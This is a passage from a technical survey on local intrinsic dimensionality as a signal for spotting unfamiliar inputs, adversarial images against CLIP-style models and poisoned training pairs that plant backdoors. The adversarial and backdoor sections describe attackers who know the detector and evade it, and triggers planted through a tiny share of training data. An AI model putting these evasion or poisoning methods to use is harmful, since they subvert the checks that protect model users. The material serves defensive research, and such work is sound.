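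On 393 real datasets, DAO had the best average rank of the four methods by a clear margin. But its gain correlated only weakly with how much LID varied within a dataset, at 0.14 for the gain over the k-NN distance and 0.34 for the gain over SLOF. The comparison may also slightly favour DAO. Anderberg and colleagues reported every method at its best neighbourhood size, which requires knowing the outliers, and DAO has a second neighbourhood size to set for the LID estimates. The datasets are general outlier benchmarks with 2 to 649 features, so the result may not carry over to the embeddings of a foundation model.

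Even so, DAO addresses the invoice problem, because it scores an input using the dimension of its surroundings. In the synthetic tests, the Levina-Bickel and TLE estimators of LID worked best, while TwoNN lost some accuracy as the clusters' dimensions diverged. TLE's smoothing across neighbours does less harm here than it would in a direct LID score, because DAO uses the dimension around the neighbours rather than around the outlier.

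### Unfamiliar objects on the road

In *SupLID*, Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie (2025) tested LID on a neural network's embeddings alongside the two usual distance scores. Their task was segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. The network had learned 19 classes from 2,975 images of city streets, and the detector had to find pixels belonging to anything outside those classes, such as an animal or lost cargo.

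Computing LID for every pixel would take too long, so Udayangani and colleagues divided each image into patches of about 200 similar, adjoining pixels. They reduced the reference set to the 400 embeddings with the lowest LID in each class, or 7,600 in all. They also set k to 400, so a neighbourhood can be as large as the entire stored sample of one class, which is very large for an estimate meant to be local.

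The table gives AUC on five test sets. Energy is a standard confidence score computed from the classifier's raw outputs, and SupLID multiplies energy by a modified LID.

| Test set | Images | LID alone | k-NN distance | Mahalanobis | Energy | SupLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIYC-Anomaly | 10 | 0.790 | 0.772 | 0.714 | 0.805 | 0.879 |
| SMIYC-Obstacle | 30 | 0.838 | 0.654 | 0.312 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
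| RoadAnomaly | 60 | 0.653 | 0.653 | 0.643 | 0.734 | 0.820 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 30 | 0.852 | 0.873 | 0.949 | 0.959 | 0.964 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 100 | 0.910 | 0.927 | 0.897 | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Mean | | 0.809 | 0.776 | 0.703 | 0.884 | 0.916 |

LID alone beats both distance scores on average only because of SMIYC-Obstacle, a set of 30 images of small objects on the road. Across the other four sets, the means are 0.801 for LID, 0.806 for the k-NN distance and 0.801 for Mahalanobis. Energy, which needs no reference set, beats LID alone on every test set.

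The better argument for LID is that it improves energy when the two are combined. Averaging energy over the patches without LID gives a mean AUC of 0.887. Multiplying by the k-NN distance instead of LID raises that to 0.897, and the full SupLID score reaches 0.916. So LID contributes something that the distance doesn't, though the gain is modest and rests on few images. The results are more reassuring on the hidden test sets of the two SMIYC benchmarks, which have 100 and 327 images. Compared with energy, SupLID cut FPR95 there from 73% to 35% for anomalies and from 16% to 12% for obstacles. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, however, it raised FPR95 from 42% to 50%.

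SupLID also uses LID in the opposite direction to the displacement calculation, aiming for normal inputs to score higher than abnormal ones. To do this, Udayangani and colleagues multiply each stored embedding by its own LID before searching for neighbours, which raised the mean AUC of LID alone from 0.809 to 0.855. They describe the altered references as a noisy, high-dimensional neighbourhood in which normal inputs are out of place. A simpler explanation is that the multiplication displaces the normal inputs by pushing the references away from them. Neither explanation shows why abnormal inputs should be displaced less, so the main argument for the change is that it improved the results. The change also makes the score even harder to interpret as a dimension.

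### When unfamiliar images have fewer dimensions

The displacement effect is a reason to watch for high scores, and *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to watch for low ones as well. The paper studies generative models that assign every image a likelihood, meaning a probability density. Low likelihood often fails to identify unfamiliar images. For example, a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles (the CIFAR-10 dataset) gives higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers (SVHN) than to CIFAR-10 images. In the paper's tests on this pair, flagging low likelihood gave an AUC of 0.063 for a normalizing flow, a generative model built from reversible transformations. Yet when such a model generates images, it never produces house numbers.

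Kamkari and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a region's density from its probability, which is roughly density times volume. A very dense region can still produce almost no samples if it is thin enough. They give the example of a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main one is a flat disc, with spread σ in two directions and ε in the third. The other is a needle, with spread σ in one direction and ε in two, and has only a tiny share δ of the probability. The needle's peak density is about δσ/ε times the disc's. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the needle is ten times as dense, although only one sample in a thousand comes from it. The disc has local dimension 2 and the needle 1, so high likelihood with low local dimension indicates a region from which the model would hardly ever generate a sample.

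Their detector therefore flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its LID is low. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, this raised the AUC from 0.063 to 0.936 for the flow and from 0.064 to 0.944 for a diffusion model. With celebrity faces as the unfamiliar images, the AUCs were only 0.655 and 0.648. Kamkari and colleagues compared the detector with other scores from generative models, but not with k-NN or Mahalanobis distances.

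These AUCs somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice. A detector with two thresholds can reach the same false-alarm rate in many ways, and the reported curve uses the best pair at each rate, which a user without examples of the unfamiliar images would have no way to identify. This curve can't fall below the one for likelihood alone, since the second threshold can always be switched off. Still, the jump from 0.06 to 0.94 is far too large to be an artefact of choosing the best thresholds, and it supports the geometric explanation.

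Kamkari and colleagues' method doesn't use neighbours. For the flow, it counts the directions in which a small change to the model's internal code noticeably changes the image. The results depend heavily on the cut-off for "noticeably". Two fixed cut-offs gave AUCs of about 0.73 on house numbers, compared with 0.936 when they tuned the cut-off so that the average LID of the training images matched an estimate from local PCA. They report that their estimator for diffusion models gives very different values from established estimators on image data, but argue that it can still detect out-of-distribution images because only the ranking of the images matters.

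They reject nearest-neighbour estimators for this task because the reference set has no samples around an unfamiliar image. The neighbour-based LID of a house number describes its position relative to the animals and vehicles in the reference set, and would probably be high. One kind of LID can therefore be high while the other is low for the same image.

The likelihood problem may also matter less for embeddings than for pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 images and another on ResNet-18 embeddings of the same images. The pixel model gave images of house numbers higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images, while the embedding model separated the two sets well without any dimension estimate. They attribute the pixel model's failure to backgrounds,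 colour and texture, which dominate its likelihoods.

Ding and colleagues also compared likelihood with the k-NN distance on embeddings from three self-supervised image models, using ImageNet as the normal data and four sets of unfamiliar images. The average AUC depended far more on the model than on the score: likelihood and k-NN distance reached 0.638 and 0.666 with MAE, 0.872 and 0.873 with DINO, and 0.932 and 0.931 with DINOv2.

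### Predicting how well a Mahalanobis detector will work

If the model matters this much, it would help to know in advance which models suit which detectors. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) uses intrinsic dimension to predict this. The study tested Mahalanobis detectors, which measure the distance from an input to the nearest class mean, rescaled by a covariance matrix that all classes share. It covered a wide range of pre-trained image models, with ImageNet as the normal data and five sets of unfamiliar images. In the results for 21 models, average FPR95 ranged from 25% to 57%, and a model's ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of how well detection worked.

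Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the normal embeddings that would predict these differences. The best simple predictor was m|s|, where m is the average LID of the normal embeddings, computed with k = 50, and s describes how the variance within classes is distributed. To find s, they rank the principal directions of this variance from largest to smallest, plot the logarithm of the variance against the rank, and fit a straight line with slope s. If each direction has about 1% less variance than the one before, |s| is about 0.01. Models with lower m|s| tended to have lower FPR95 for all the Mahalanobis variants they tried.

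The explanation is less convincing than the pattern. Janiak and colleagues describe a trade-off in which classes must be compact if a model has few local directions but can be looser if it has more. They also take a steep slope as a sign of compact classes. By that reasoning, a low LID with a shallow slope should be a bad combination, yet it gives the lowest product.

They then tried to use the product to improve a given model. They divided each embedding by its length raised to a power β, so that β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 scales it to length 1. They chose β for each model from how m|s| changed with β, using only normal data. The table shows the resulting FPR95 in per cent, averaged over the five test sets, for three image encoders that began as part of CLIP-style models and for all 21 models together.

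| Model | k-NN distance | Mahalanobis, β = 0 | Mahalanobis, β = 1 | Mahalanobis, chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP base, fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K | 41.1 | 40.2 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| CLIP base, fine-tuned on ImageNet-12K, then 1K | 32.5 | 33.5 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| CLIP large, fine-tuned on ImageNet-12K, then 1K | 30.1 | 29.7 | 27.1 | 26.7 |
| Mean of 21 models | 42.3 | 40.4 | 37.6 | 37.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from scaling every embedding to length 1, which requires no dimension estimate. Choosing β for each model lowers the average by only another 0.4 points. The rule for choosing β is also awkward, because it usually picks the value at which the product peaks, even though across models a lower product goes with better detection. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern across models may not hold within a single model.

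The product m|s| is a single number for a model and its normal data, so it doesn't score individual inputs. It can help someone choose a model or a normalisation before deployment, but detection still relies entirely on the Mahalanobis distance. This use of LID also tolerates more error in the estimates than scoring inputs would, because a bias shared equally by all the models wouldn't change their order, and averaging over thousands of inputs removes most of the scatter.

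Intrinsic dimension may not be necessary even for this purpose. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight other geometric measurements, such as how tightly each class clusters and how well the class means line up with the classifier's weights, to predict which detectors would work well. They trained the predictor on one network architecture and applied it to another. The predictor's shortlists reduced the average shortfall from the best available detector by 51% to 84% compared with always using the best single score. Nobody seems to have compared these measurements with m|s| on the same models.

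### CLIP-style models

Very few studies directly test LID on CLIP-style or other multimodal models under natural shift, and there may be none that use it to score individual inputs. Two studies come close. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues score individual inputs to vision-language models, but they do so to detect deliberate perturbations. Janiak and colleagues include encoders with CLIP pre-training, but only after fine-tuning them as ordinary image classifiers, and they use LID to describe the reference data.

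*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) surveys research on natural shift in these models, most of which has relied on the match between images and text prompts. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful benchmark for new methods. With ImageNet as the normal data and four sets of unfamiliar images, maximum concept matching on a standard CLIP model had an average AUC of 0.908. Averaging the matching scores from several well-chosen layers raised it to 0.935. Single intermediate layers rarely beat the last one, so a test of LID on CLIP should probably start with the last layer and then try combinations.

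LID would be easy to compute in such a test. The squared distance between two embeddings of length 1 is 2(1 − c), where c is their cosine similarity. An input whose five most similar references have similarities of 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84 has an LID of about 8.4. Lowering each similarity by 0.3 raises the LID to about 27. As with the displaced input, much of the increase reflects the loss of similarity, which the k-NN distance already measures.

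LID could still be useful alongside concept matching, since it compares images with images and doesn't depend on how the prompts are worded. SupLID's gains when combined with energy make this plausible. But k-NN and Mahalanobis distances on the image embeddings have the same advantage, so a convincing test would have to show that LID improves concept matching more than either distance does when combined with it in the same way.

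## Detecting adversarial images in vision-language models

Adversarial images can raise LID in the same way as naturally unfamiliar ones, because an attack has to move an image's embedding to make the model err. But the attacker chooses how the embedding moves, and an attacker who knows that LID is used for detection can try to keep it low.

### LID at every layer of a classifier

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested this idea on three small image classifiers, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN). They estimated each image's LID at every layer from its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 normal images. They then trained a logistic regression on labelled normal, adversarial and randomly noisy images to combine the estimates from all layers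 into one weighted score. They labelled the noisy images as normal so that the detector would not treat harmless noise as an attack.

Across five attacks on each of three datasets, LID's AUC ranged from 0.824 to 0.998. In all 15 cases, LID beat kernel density (how crowded the normal data are around a point), model uncertainty, and the two combined. Against the strongest attack then known, its AUC was between 0.976 and 0.992. On CIFAR-10, LID was of little use in the convolutional layers and worked best at the final layer.

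The test somewhat favoured the detector. Before attacking any images, Ma and colleagues discarded those that the classifier already got wrong, which for CIFAR-10 was about 15% of the images. These were presumably among the most unusual normal images, and a detector in real use would have to handle them without raising false alarms.

Ma and colleagues argue that adversarial images have high LID because an attack can change every pixel, which puts the images in a region with far more dimensions than the surface where normal images lie. But the detector measures only distances to normal images, so the images' displacement from that surface is enough to explain the increase. To show LID's advantage over plain distance, they draw two points that have the same mean neighbour distance, 0.19, but LID estimates of 1.53 and 4.36. Their experiments did not include plain distance, so the drawing shows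 only that LID could add information to it.

### Attacks that the 2018 detector missed

Some attacks have a setting that controls how strongly the classifier must favor the wrong class. Ma and colleagues used the lowest value for their strongest attack. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested higher values in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, each time training the detector on the same attack and setting used to test it. On CIFAR-10, the AUC fell from 0.991 at a setting of 0 to 0.832 at 20, and the share of attacks detected fell from 89% to 43%. One version of a second attack evaded detection more than half the time even at the lowest setting.

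Training on a mixture of settings made the detector worse, and it caught fewer than 45% of the attacks at every setting on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that logistic regression gives each layer a single weight. If weak attacks raise the LID at some layer and strong ones leave it unchanged or lower it, no single weight for that layer will work for both.

The detector also performed poorly on adversarial images that Lu and colleagues made using a different classifier. On MNIST, it detected 31% of the images from one such attack at the highest setting. About 68% of the images escaped detection and fooled the classifier. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

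Ma and colleagues had tried an attack designed to keep LID low. It failed on between 95.7% and 100% of images, and they concluded that adding LID to the attacker's goals did not make detection harder. This is weak evidence of security, because their attack penalised large alterations but set no limit on them. Without a limit, the attacker could in principle always succeed by turning the picture into an ordinary photograph of something else, which would have an ordinary LID. The near-total failure therefore suggests that the search for an adversarial image worked badly.

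### Two kinds of vision-language model

In GeoDetect, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues applied the method to vision-language models, alongside k-NN distance, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density. They tested aligned models, which keep their image and text encoders separate, and fused models, which pass both embeddings through a third encoder to produce a combined representation. The aligned models were two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with a vision transformer (ViT). The fused models were ALBEF and TCL.

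Attackers can therefore alter the image to disrupt the image embedding or the fused representation, or alter the image and its text together. The table shows AUC on ImageNet for each attack, with maximum concept matching for comparison.

| Model and target | LID | k-NN distance | Mahalanobis | Kernel density | Concept matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ResNet-50, image embedding | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.987 | 0.861 |
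| CLIP-ResNet-50, image and text | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.993 | 0.808 |
| ALBEF, image embedding | 0.919 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.922 |
| ALBEF, fused representation | 0.788 | 0.519 | 0.814 | 0.668 | 0.630 |
| ALBEF, image and text | 0.939 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.967 | 0.921 |

LID and k-NN distance both detect adversarial images almost perfectly on CLIP. With either score, a threshold that catches 95% of attacks flags fewer than 2% of normal images. Concept matching does much worse, probably because an attack on CLIP can produce a convincing match to the wrong concept.

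On ALBEF, LID detects attacks less well than the other three geometric scores, except when the attack targets the fused representation. That attack is much harder for every score to detect. A LID threshold that catches 95% of the attacked images also flags 68% of the normal ones, compared with 65% for the Mahalanobis distance.

Results on small images are a poor guide to performance on larger ones. Against the same fused attack, LID had an AUC of almost 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.966 on STL-10, which has larger images, while the AUC of k-NN distance dropped from 0.993 to 0.760. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels and contain little fine detail once enlarged, so the alterations may stand out more than they would in a normal photograph.

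### Why attacked embeddings should lie farther away

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues offer a theory of why these scores work. It starts from the observation that clean embeddings in vision-language models are anisotropic, meaning they vary a lot in a few directions and little in most. By three measures, these embeddings appeared more anisotropic than those of an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier.

One of the three measures is hard to interpret because it divides the effective number of directions by log D, where D is the number of dimensions in the embedding. A perfectly even spread would score 269 with 2,048 dimensions but only 82 with 512, so a model with fewer dimensions can score lower without being more anisotropic.

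The theory then assumes that clean embeddings lie near a surface and that clean and attacked embeddings both follow Gaussian distributions. From this, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues derive a formula for the best attacked version of an embedding z:

z′ = λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹ z,

where Σ is the covariance of the clean embeddings, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. In a direction where the clean embeddings have variance v, the formula multiplies the embedding's component by λ/(λ + v). They interpret this as suppressing the directions along the surface and amplifying those that lead away from it. But the multiplier is always below 1, so the formula shrinks every component. The directions leading away from the surface gain only a larger share of what remains.

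Shrinking the embedding may even bring it closer to the clean ones. If the clean embeddings are centred on the origin, a shorter vector has a smaller average squared distance to them. Shrinking can increase that distance only if the clean embeddings lie to one side of the origin. This is probably true of CLIP, whose embeddings occupy a narrow cone.

According to the main theorem, an embedding more than three times as far from the surface as any clean embedding must have a larger average distance to clean embeddings than a clean embedding does. This does not follow from distance off the surface alone. For example, the centre of a circle is one radius from every point on the circle, while two random points on the circle are about 1.27 radii apart on average. Gaussian clouds also allow exceptions, since an attack could move an outlying image's embedding towards the middle of the cloud and slightly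 off the surface.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption by saying that irregular data look roughly Gaussian within small regions. That doesn't help much, because the theorem averages over clean embeddings from the whole distribution.

The measurements are more convincing than the theorem. In CLIP-ResNet-50, attacked images had more of their energy in the directions where clean images have the least. The ten main directions of the clean data also reconstructed attacked embeddings less accurately than clean ones. However, the distributions of clean and attacked embeddings differed most along the first 20 or so main directions, so the attacks do more than move embeddings off the surface.

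In earlier work, *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) linked LID more directly to the size of the displacement. They derived upper and lower bounds on the LID of a displaced point and showed that the lower bound in particular rises with the displacement. This supports using LID to detect large displacements, but it also means that small ones may not stand out.

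The direction of the move also matters. Weerasinghe and colleagues show that when a move makes an angle θ with the line towards a reference embedding at distance x, it increases that distance only if it is longer than 2x cos θ. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to that line, so cos θ is close to 0 and almost any random move increases the distance. But attacks aren't random, and if one pushes a picture of a cat towards the embeddings of dogs, cos θ is positive for those dogs and the picture can end up close to many of them. This may be why the 2018 detector missed attacks that made the classifier very confident in the wrong answer.

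### Many layers against one

Like the 2018 detector, GeoDetect computes LID at several layers and combines the results with a logistic regression trained on labelled examples of the attack. In fused models, the regression's inputs include the LID of the fused representation. GeoDetect computes its other three scores from the image encoder's output alone and compares each with a threshold.

LID's advantage is largest when an attack targets the fused representation, because k-NN distance is then measured on a different representation from the one under attack. The image-caption matching results on Flickr30k and COCO fit this explanation. Across the four models, LID won all four comparisons where the attack targeted the fused representation, while k-NN distance won all 16 where the attack targeted the image embedding or altered image and text together.

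A trained classifier can also learn from its examples whether large or small distances indicate an attack, whereas a fixed rule may always treat large distances as suspicious. When the attack targeted TCL's fused representation, k-NN distance had AUCs of only 0.329 on Flickr30k and 0.339 on COCO. The attacked images were usually closer to their clean neighbours than clean images were, contrary to the theory's prediction. Reversing the score would raise the AUCs to 0.671 and 0.661. LID scored 0.847 and 0.840 in the same two tests, so its lead over k-NN distance would fall from about 0.5 to about 0.18 with the reversal.

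A fair comparison would use the same layers and classifier for every score. Even without the same layers and classifier as LID, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than LID at detecting attacks on ALBEF's fused representation on ImageNet. The GeoDetect results therefore don't show that dimension is a better signal than distance.

### A neighbourhood that covers most of the batch

For CLIP, GeoDetect draws 128 random clean images and computes LID from the nearest 100, or 78% of the batch. For the fused models, it uses the nearest 40 of 64. By comparison, the nearest 20 images in a reference set of 50,000 would be only 0.04% of the data. An estimate computed from most of the batch describes the whole distribution of images, so it isn't a local dimension.

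On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a batch of 128 has only about a 12% chance of containing an image from the test image's category. The score therefore measures how similar the distances are between the test image and a set of mostly unrelated images. It can still be useful for detection, because displacing the test image affects all these distances, and an estimate from 100 neighbours varies less than one from 20.

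The k-NN distance in GeoDetect uses only the nearest 10 images, so the two scores also differ in how much of the batch they use. Testing both with the same k would help separate the effect of using ratios from that of using more neighbours.

The averaging inside LID may also discard useful information. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) uses multiLID, a variant first designed for adversarial images. MultiLID gives the classifier each neighbour's log ratio separately, so ten neighbours produce 80 features where ordinary LID produces 8. The argument is that a sum mixes information about close and distant neighbours. A classifier trained on the separate ratios can learn any pattern in them that marks an attack, even one that doesn't correspond to a dimension.

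### Attackers who know the detector

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew the model, the score and the rule for setting the threshold, but not which clean images the detector would draw as its reference batch. The table shows how the AUC changed when these attackers tried to keep each score low.

| Model and target | LID, Flickr30k | LID, COCO | k-NN, Flickr30k | k-NN, COCO |
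|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ResNet-50, image embedding | 0.985 → 0.838 | 0.995 → 0.931 | 1.000 → 0.678 | 1.000 → 0.745 |
| CLIP-ViT, image embedding | 0.994 → 0.316 | 1.000 → 0.838 | 1.000 → 0.612 | 1.000 → 0.684 |
| CLIP-ViT, image and text | 0.966 → 0.522 | 0.991 → 0.870 | 0.996 → 0.597 | 0.995 → 0.677 |
| ALBEF, image embedding | 0.950 → 0.718 | 0.918 → 0.899 | 0.998 → 0.514 | 0.985 → 0.715 |
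| ALBEF, fused representation | 0.743 → 0.898 | 0.799 → 0.923 | 0.548 → 0.498 | 0.570 → 0.699 |
| TCL, fused representation | 0.847 → 0.918 | 0.840 → 0.946 | 0.329 → 0.506 | 0.339 → 0.740 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect still reliably separates attacked from clean images across all the models. The figures for CLIP-ViT on Flickr30k contradict this. When the attack changed only the image, the detector usually scored clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. When the attack changed both image and text, the detector performed close to chance.

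Other results give the claim some support. LID kept a higher AUC than k-NN distance in 18 of the 20 comparisons, all except the two for CLIP-ViT on Flickr30k. On COCO, its AUC against informed attackers stayed above 0.83 for every model and target. These figures don't show how many of the altered images still fooled the model, so some of those that evaded detection may have been harmless.

LID's AUC rose when informed attackers targeted the fused representation, which is odd because they were trying to avoid the detector. For ALBEF on Flickr30k, it rose from 0.743 to 0.898. The lower figure is still the relevant one, because an attacker could simply use the original attack. The rise suggests that the simulated attackers searched badly, though part of it may come from a change in the detector's settings, since the informed tests on fused models used 20 neighbours from a batch of 32.

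The simulated attackers also assumed 20 neighbours when attacking CLIP, while the detector used 100. An attacker who knew the real number might evade the detector more often, so the AUCs could be lower than those in the table.

### A test against response profiles

*TTP*, a 2026 paper that proposes a different defence for CLIP, likewise argues that existing test-time methods do not reliably distinguish clean from adversarial inputs.

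In October 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compared LID with several rivals under attacks that took each detector into account. They used the same CLIP-style encoder, images and attack settings throughout. LID came last on both datasets:

| Score | Mean AUC, CIFAR-10 | Mean AUC, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.656 | 0.648 |
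| k-NN distance | 0.692 | 0.738 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.693 | 0.732 |
| Kernel density | 0.689 | 0.752 |
| Response profile | 0.793 | 0.838 |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector, the response profile, measures how well an image matches 70 general text prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other broad subjects. It summarises the pattern in 43 numbers, which a small neural network classifies. Some of those numbers record how much the image's embedding and its matches change when the picture is slightly shifted, blurred or changed in contrast. Of the feature groups they added to the basic summaries of the matches, this one gave the largest improvement.

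The response profile may lead partly because it is harder to attack. Searching for an image that fools both the model and a detector with many components is harder than searching for one that keeps a single score low. A weak search can make a detector look stronger than it is, as happened with the failed attack in 2018.

A detector should also recognise attacks it was not trained on. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained theirs on one attack and tested it on four others, across three datasets and three CLIP-style encoders. The AUC ranged from 0.901 to 0.998. They ran this test only on the response profile, so the results don't show whether LID generalises better or worse. Ma and colleagues had run a similar test on their CIFAR-10 classifier, training the LID detector on the simplest attack. Its AUC on the four others ranged from 0.823 to 0.933.

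The response profile takes about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for k-NN distance, and it doesn't always beat simpler methods. With one encoder on a small version of ImageNet, the model's own confidence detected four of the five attacks slightly better, though the attackers in that test were not trying to avoid detection.

### Excess dimension in what the model accepts

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses dimension to explain why adversarial images exist. It studies the set of all images that a model accepts as examples of a concept, rather than the location of a single image. For a classifier, this set contains every possible image that it labels as, say, "cat" with more than 90% confidence. For CLIP, the set contains every image whose similarity to a text prompt is at least 0.6, about twice that of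 a normal photograph.

They measure dimension mainly by the participation ratio:

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. If 100 directions share the variance equally, the ratio is 100, and if one direction has nearly all of it, the ratio is close to 1.

The images that CLIP accepted as a concept had a participation ratio above 135,000, out of a maximum of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of the same kind of scene. A prompt made of meaningless letters gave much the same result as a real concept. TwoNN estimates for the accepted images were at least 3,450, which Salvatore and colleagues treat as a lower bound on the true dimension. That seems right, because even 5,000 points spread evenly through a ball with 150,528 dimensions would give an estimate of only about 2,900.

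If the accepted images fill almost every direction, any picture is likely to have one nearby that the model accepts as a cat. A simple calculation shows why. Take a random point in a cube whose sides have length 1, and a set of accepted points that extends in d of the cube's D directions. In each missing direction, the point and the set differ by a squared distance of 1/6 on average, so together the missing directions contribute about

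(D − d)/6.

For small images with D = 3,072, this is about 500 when the set has few dimensions and nearly 0 when it has almost 3,072. In the full calculation, the distance in the remaining directions adds an amount that depends on the set's size.

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 classifiers that varied in resistance to attack. In the more resistant ones, the accepted images had a lower participation ratio and lay farther from random noise. Even for the most resistant, the ratio was about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images.

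This pattern is real, but "dimension" is a misleading name for what the participation ratio measures, which is how evenly the sampled images spread across directions. If a classifier's confidence varies continuously with the pixels, any image it accepts with 95% confidence sits inside a small ball of images it accepts with more than 90%. The set of accepted images therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the classifier resists attacks.

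The comparison with people is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues compare all the images a model would accept with existing photographs, not with all the images a person would accept. People still recognise a cat when faint noise changes every pixel, so the set of images they accept also extends in every direction. That set is probably much thinner than the model's in most directions, and this difference would still support the basic explanation.

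Some of the correlation comes from the sampling method. Each sampled image starts as random noise, which varies evenly in every direction, and is changed until the model accepts it. If a small change is enough, the result is still mostly noise and has a high participation ratio. A resistant model requires larger changes, which leave less of the original noise. The participation ratio and the distance from noise therefore partly measure the same thing.

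This explanation does not predict a high LID for an adversarial image, because the participation ratio describes the spread of accepted images in pixel space, while a detector based on LID compares one embedding with clean embeddings. It does suggest that attackers who know about the detector may be able to evade it. If a very large set of altered images fools the model, some of them are likely to have ordinary detector scores as well. A trained detector is also a classifier, so it may accept as clean many images that look nothing like its reference set.

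### Poisoned training pairs

Attackers can also tamper with the image-caption pairs that CLIP learns from. In a backdoor attack, a small number of poisoned pairs teach the model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears in a picture. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoning 0.01% of the training data can be enough. Here the detector searches the training set for poisoned pairs instead of checking new images as they arrive.

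Huang and colleagues trained CLIP models on poisoned versions of CC3M, a web collection of image-text pairs, of which they could obtain 2.3 million. They then scored each image against a random batch from the same collection, without knowing which images were clean. They compared LID with the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, SLOF, and DAO, which adjusts SLOF for the dimension around the neighbours. The table gives the mean AUC over ten poisoning attacks, with the range for LID in brackets.

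| Image encoder | LID | k-th neighbour distance | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.730 (0.430–0.993) | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.529 (0.129–0.888) | 0.925 | 0.924 | 0.915 |

LID is unreliable here, and DAO's dimension adjustment does not improve on SLOF. LID probably fails because poisoned images with the same trigger have very similar embeddings. A poisoned image in a batch of 1,024 has about a 10% chance of sharing the batch with another one at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, and a 64% chance at 0.1%. The second poisoned image acts like a near-copy of the first, which lowers the LID estimate but hardly changes the distance to the k-th neighbour.

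The results broadly fit this explanation. With the ResNet-50 encoder, LID's AUC was 0.993 for a patch trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, but it was between 0.430 and 0.611 for the five attacks that used another single trigger at 0.1%. When the 0.1% was split among three triggers, so that fewer poisoned images resembled one another, the AUC was at least 0.949.

The simpler scores were good enough to clean the data. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new ResNet-50 CLIP model on the rest. Most attacks then succeeded less than 1% of the time, and the model's accuracy on normal images hardly changed. Scoring the whole dataset took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs.

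The same scores also revealed an apparently unintentional problem in the original CC3M, which contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption, about 0.03% of the collection. Huang and colleagues recovered a trigger pattern for this caption from their own model and from a public OpenCLIP model trained on a larger collection. Adding the pattern to ImageNet pictures made their model give the birthday-cake answer 92% of the time and the OpenCLIP model 99% of the time.

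## The dimension of a single input's own tokens

A detector can also estimate a dimension from a single input, using only the point cloud of a prompt's tokens or an image's patches. Each token's nearest neighbours are then other tokens of the same prompt. Repeating the estimate at every layer of a 32-layer model gives a profile of 32 numbers.

A dimension of 11, however, would be high for a medical abstract but unremarkable for a short story. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) measured within-input dimension in more than 170,000 texts. Scientific and technical writing averaged between 7.5 and 8, news and encyclopedia articles between 8 and 9, and essays, forum posts and fiction between 9 and 10.5. A detector therefore still needs a reference set of normal inputs, but it only has to store their dimensions, not their embeddings.

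Dimension also varies with the level of the language. Pedashenko and colleagues compared versions of 189 texts written for learners at different levels, and found that the elementary versions averaged 9.5 and the advanced ones 12.5. Dimension was generally higher in texts with varied vocabulary and lower in those with repetition from sentence to sentence. This fits how the estimators work, because a word that recurs in similar contexts produces nearly identical embeddings.

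### Shuffled words and surprising text

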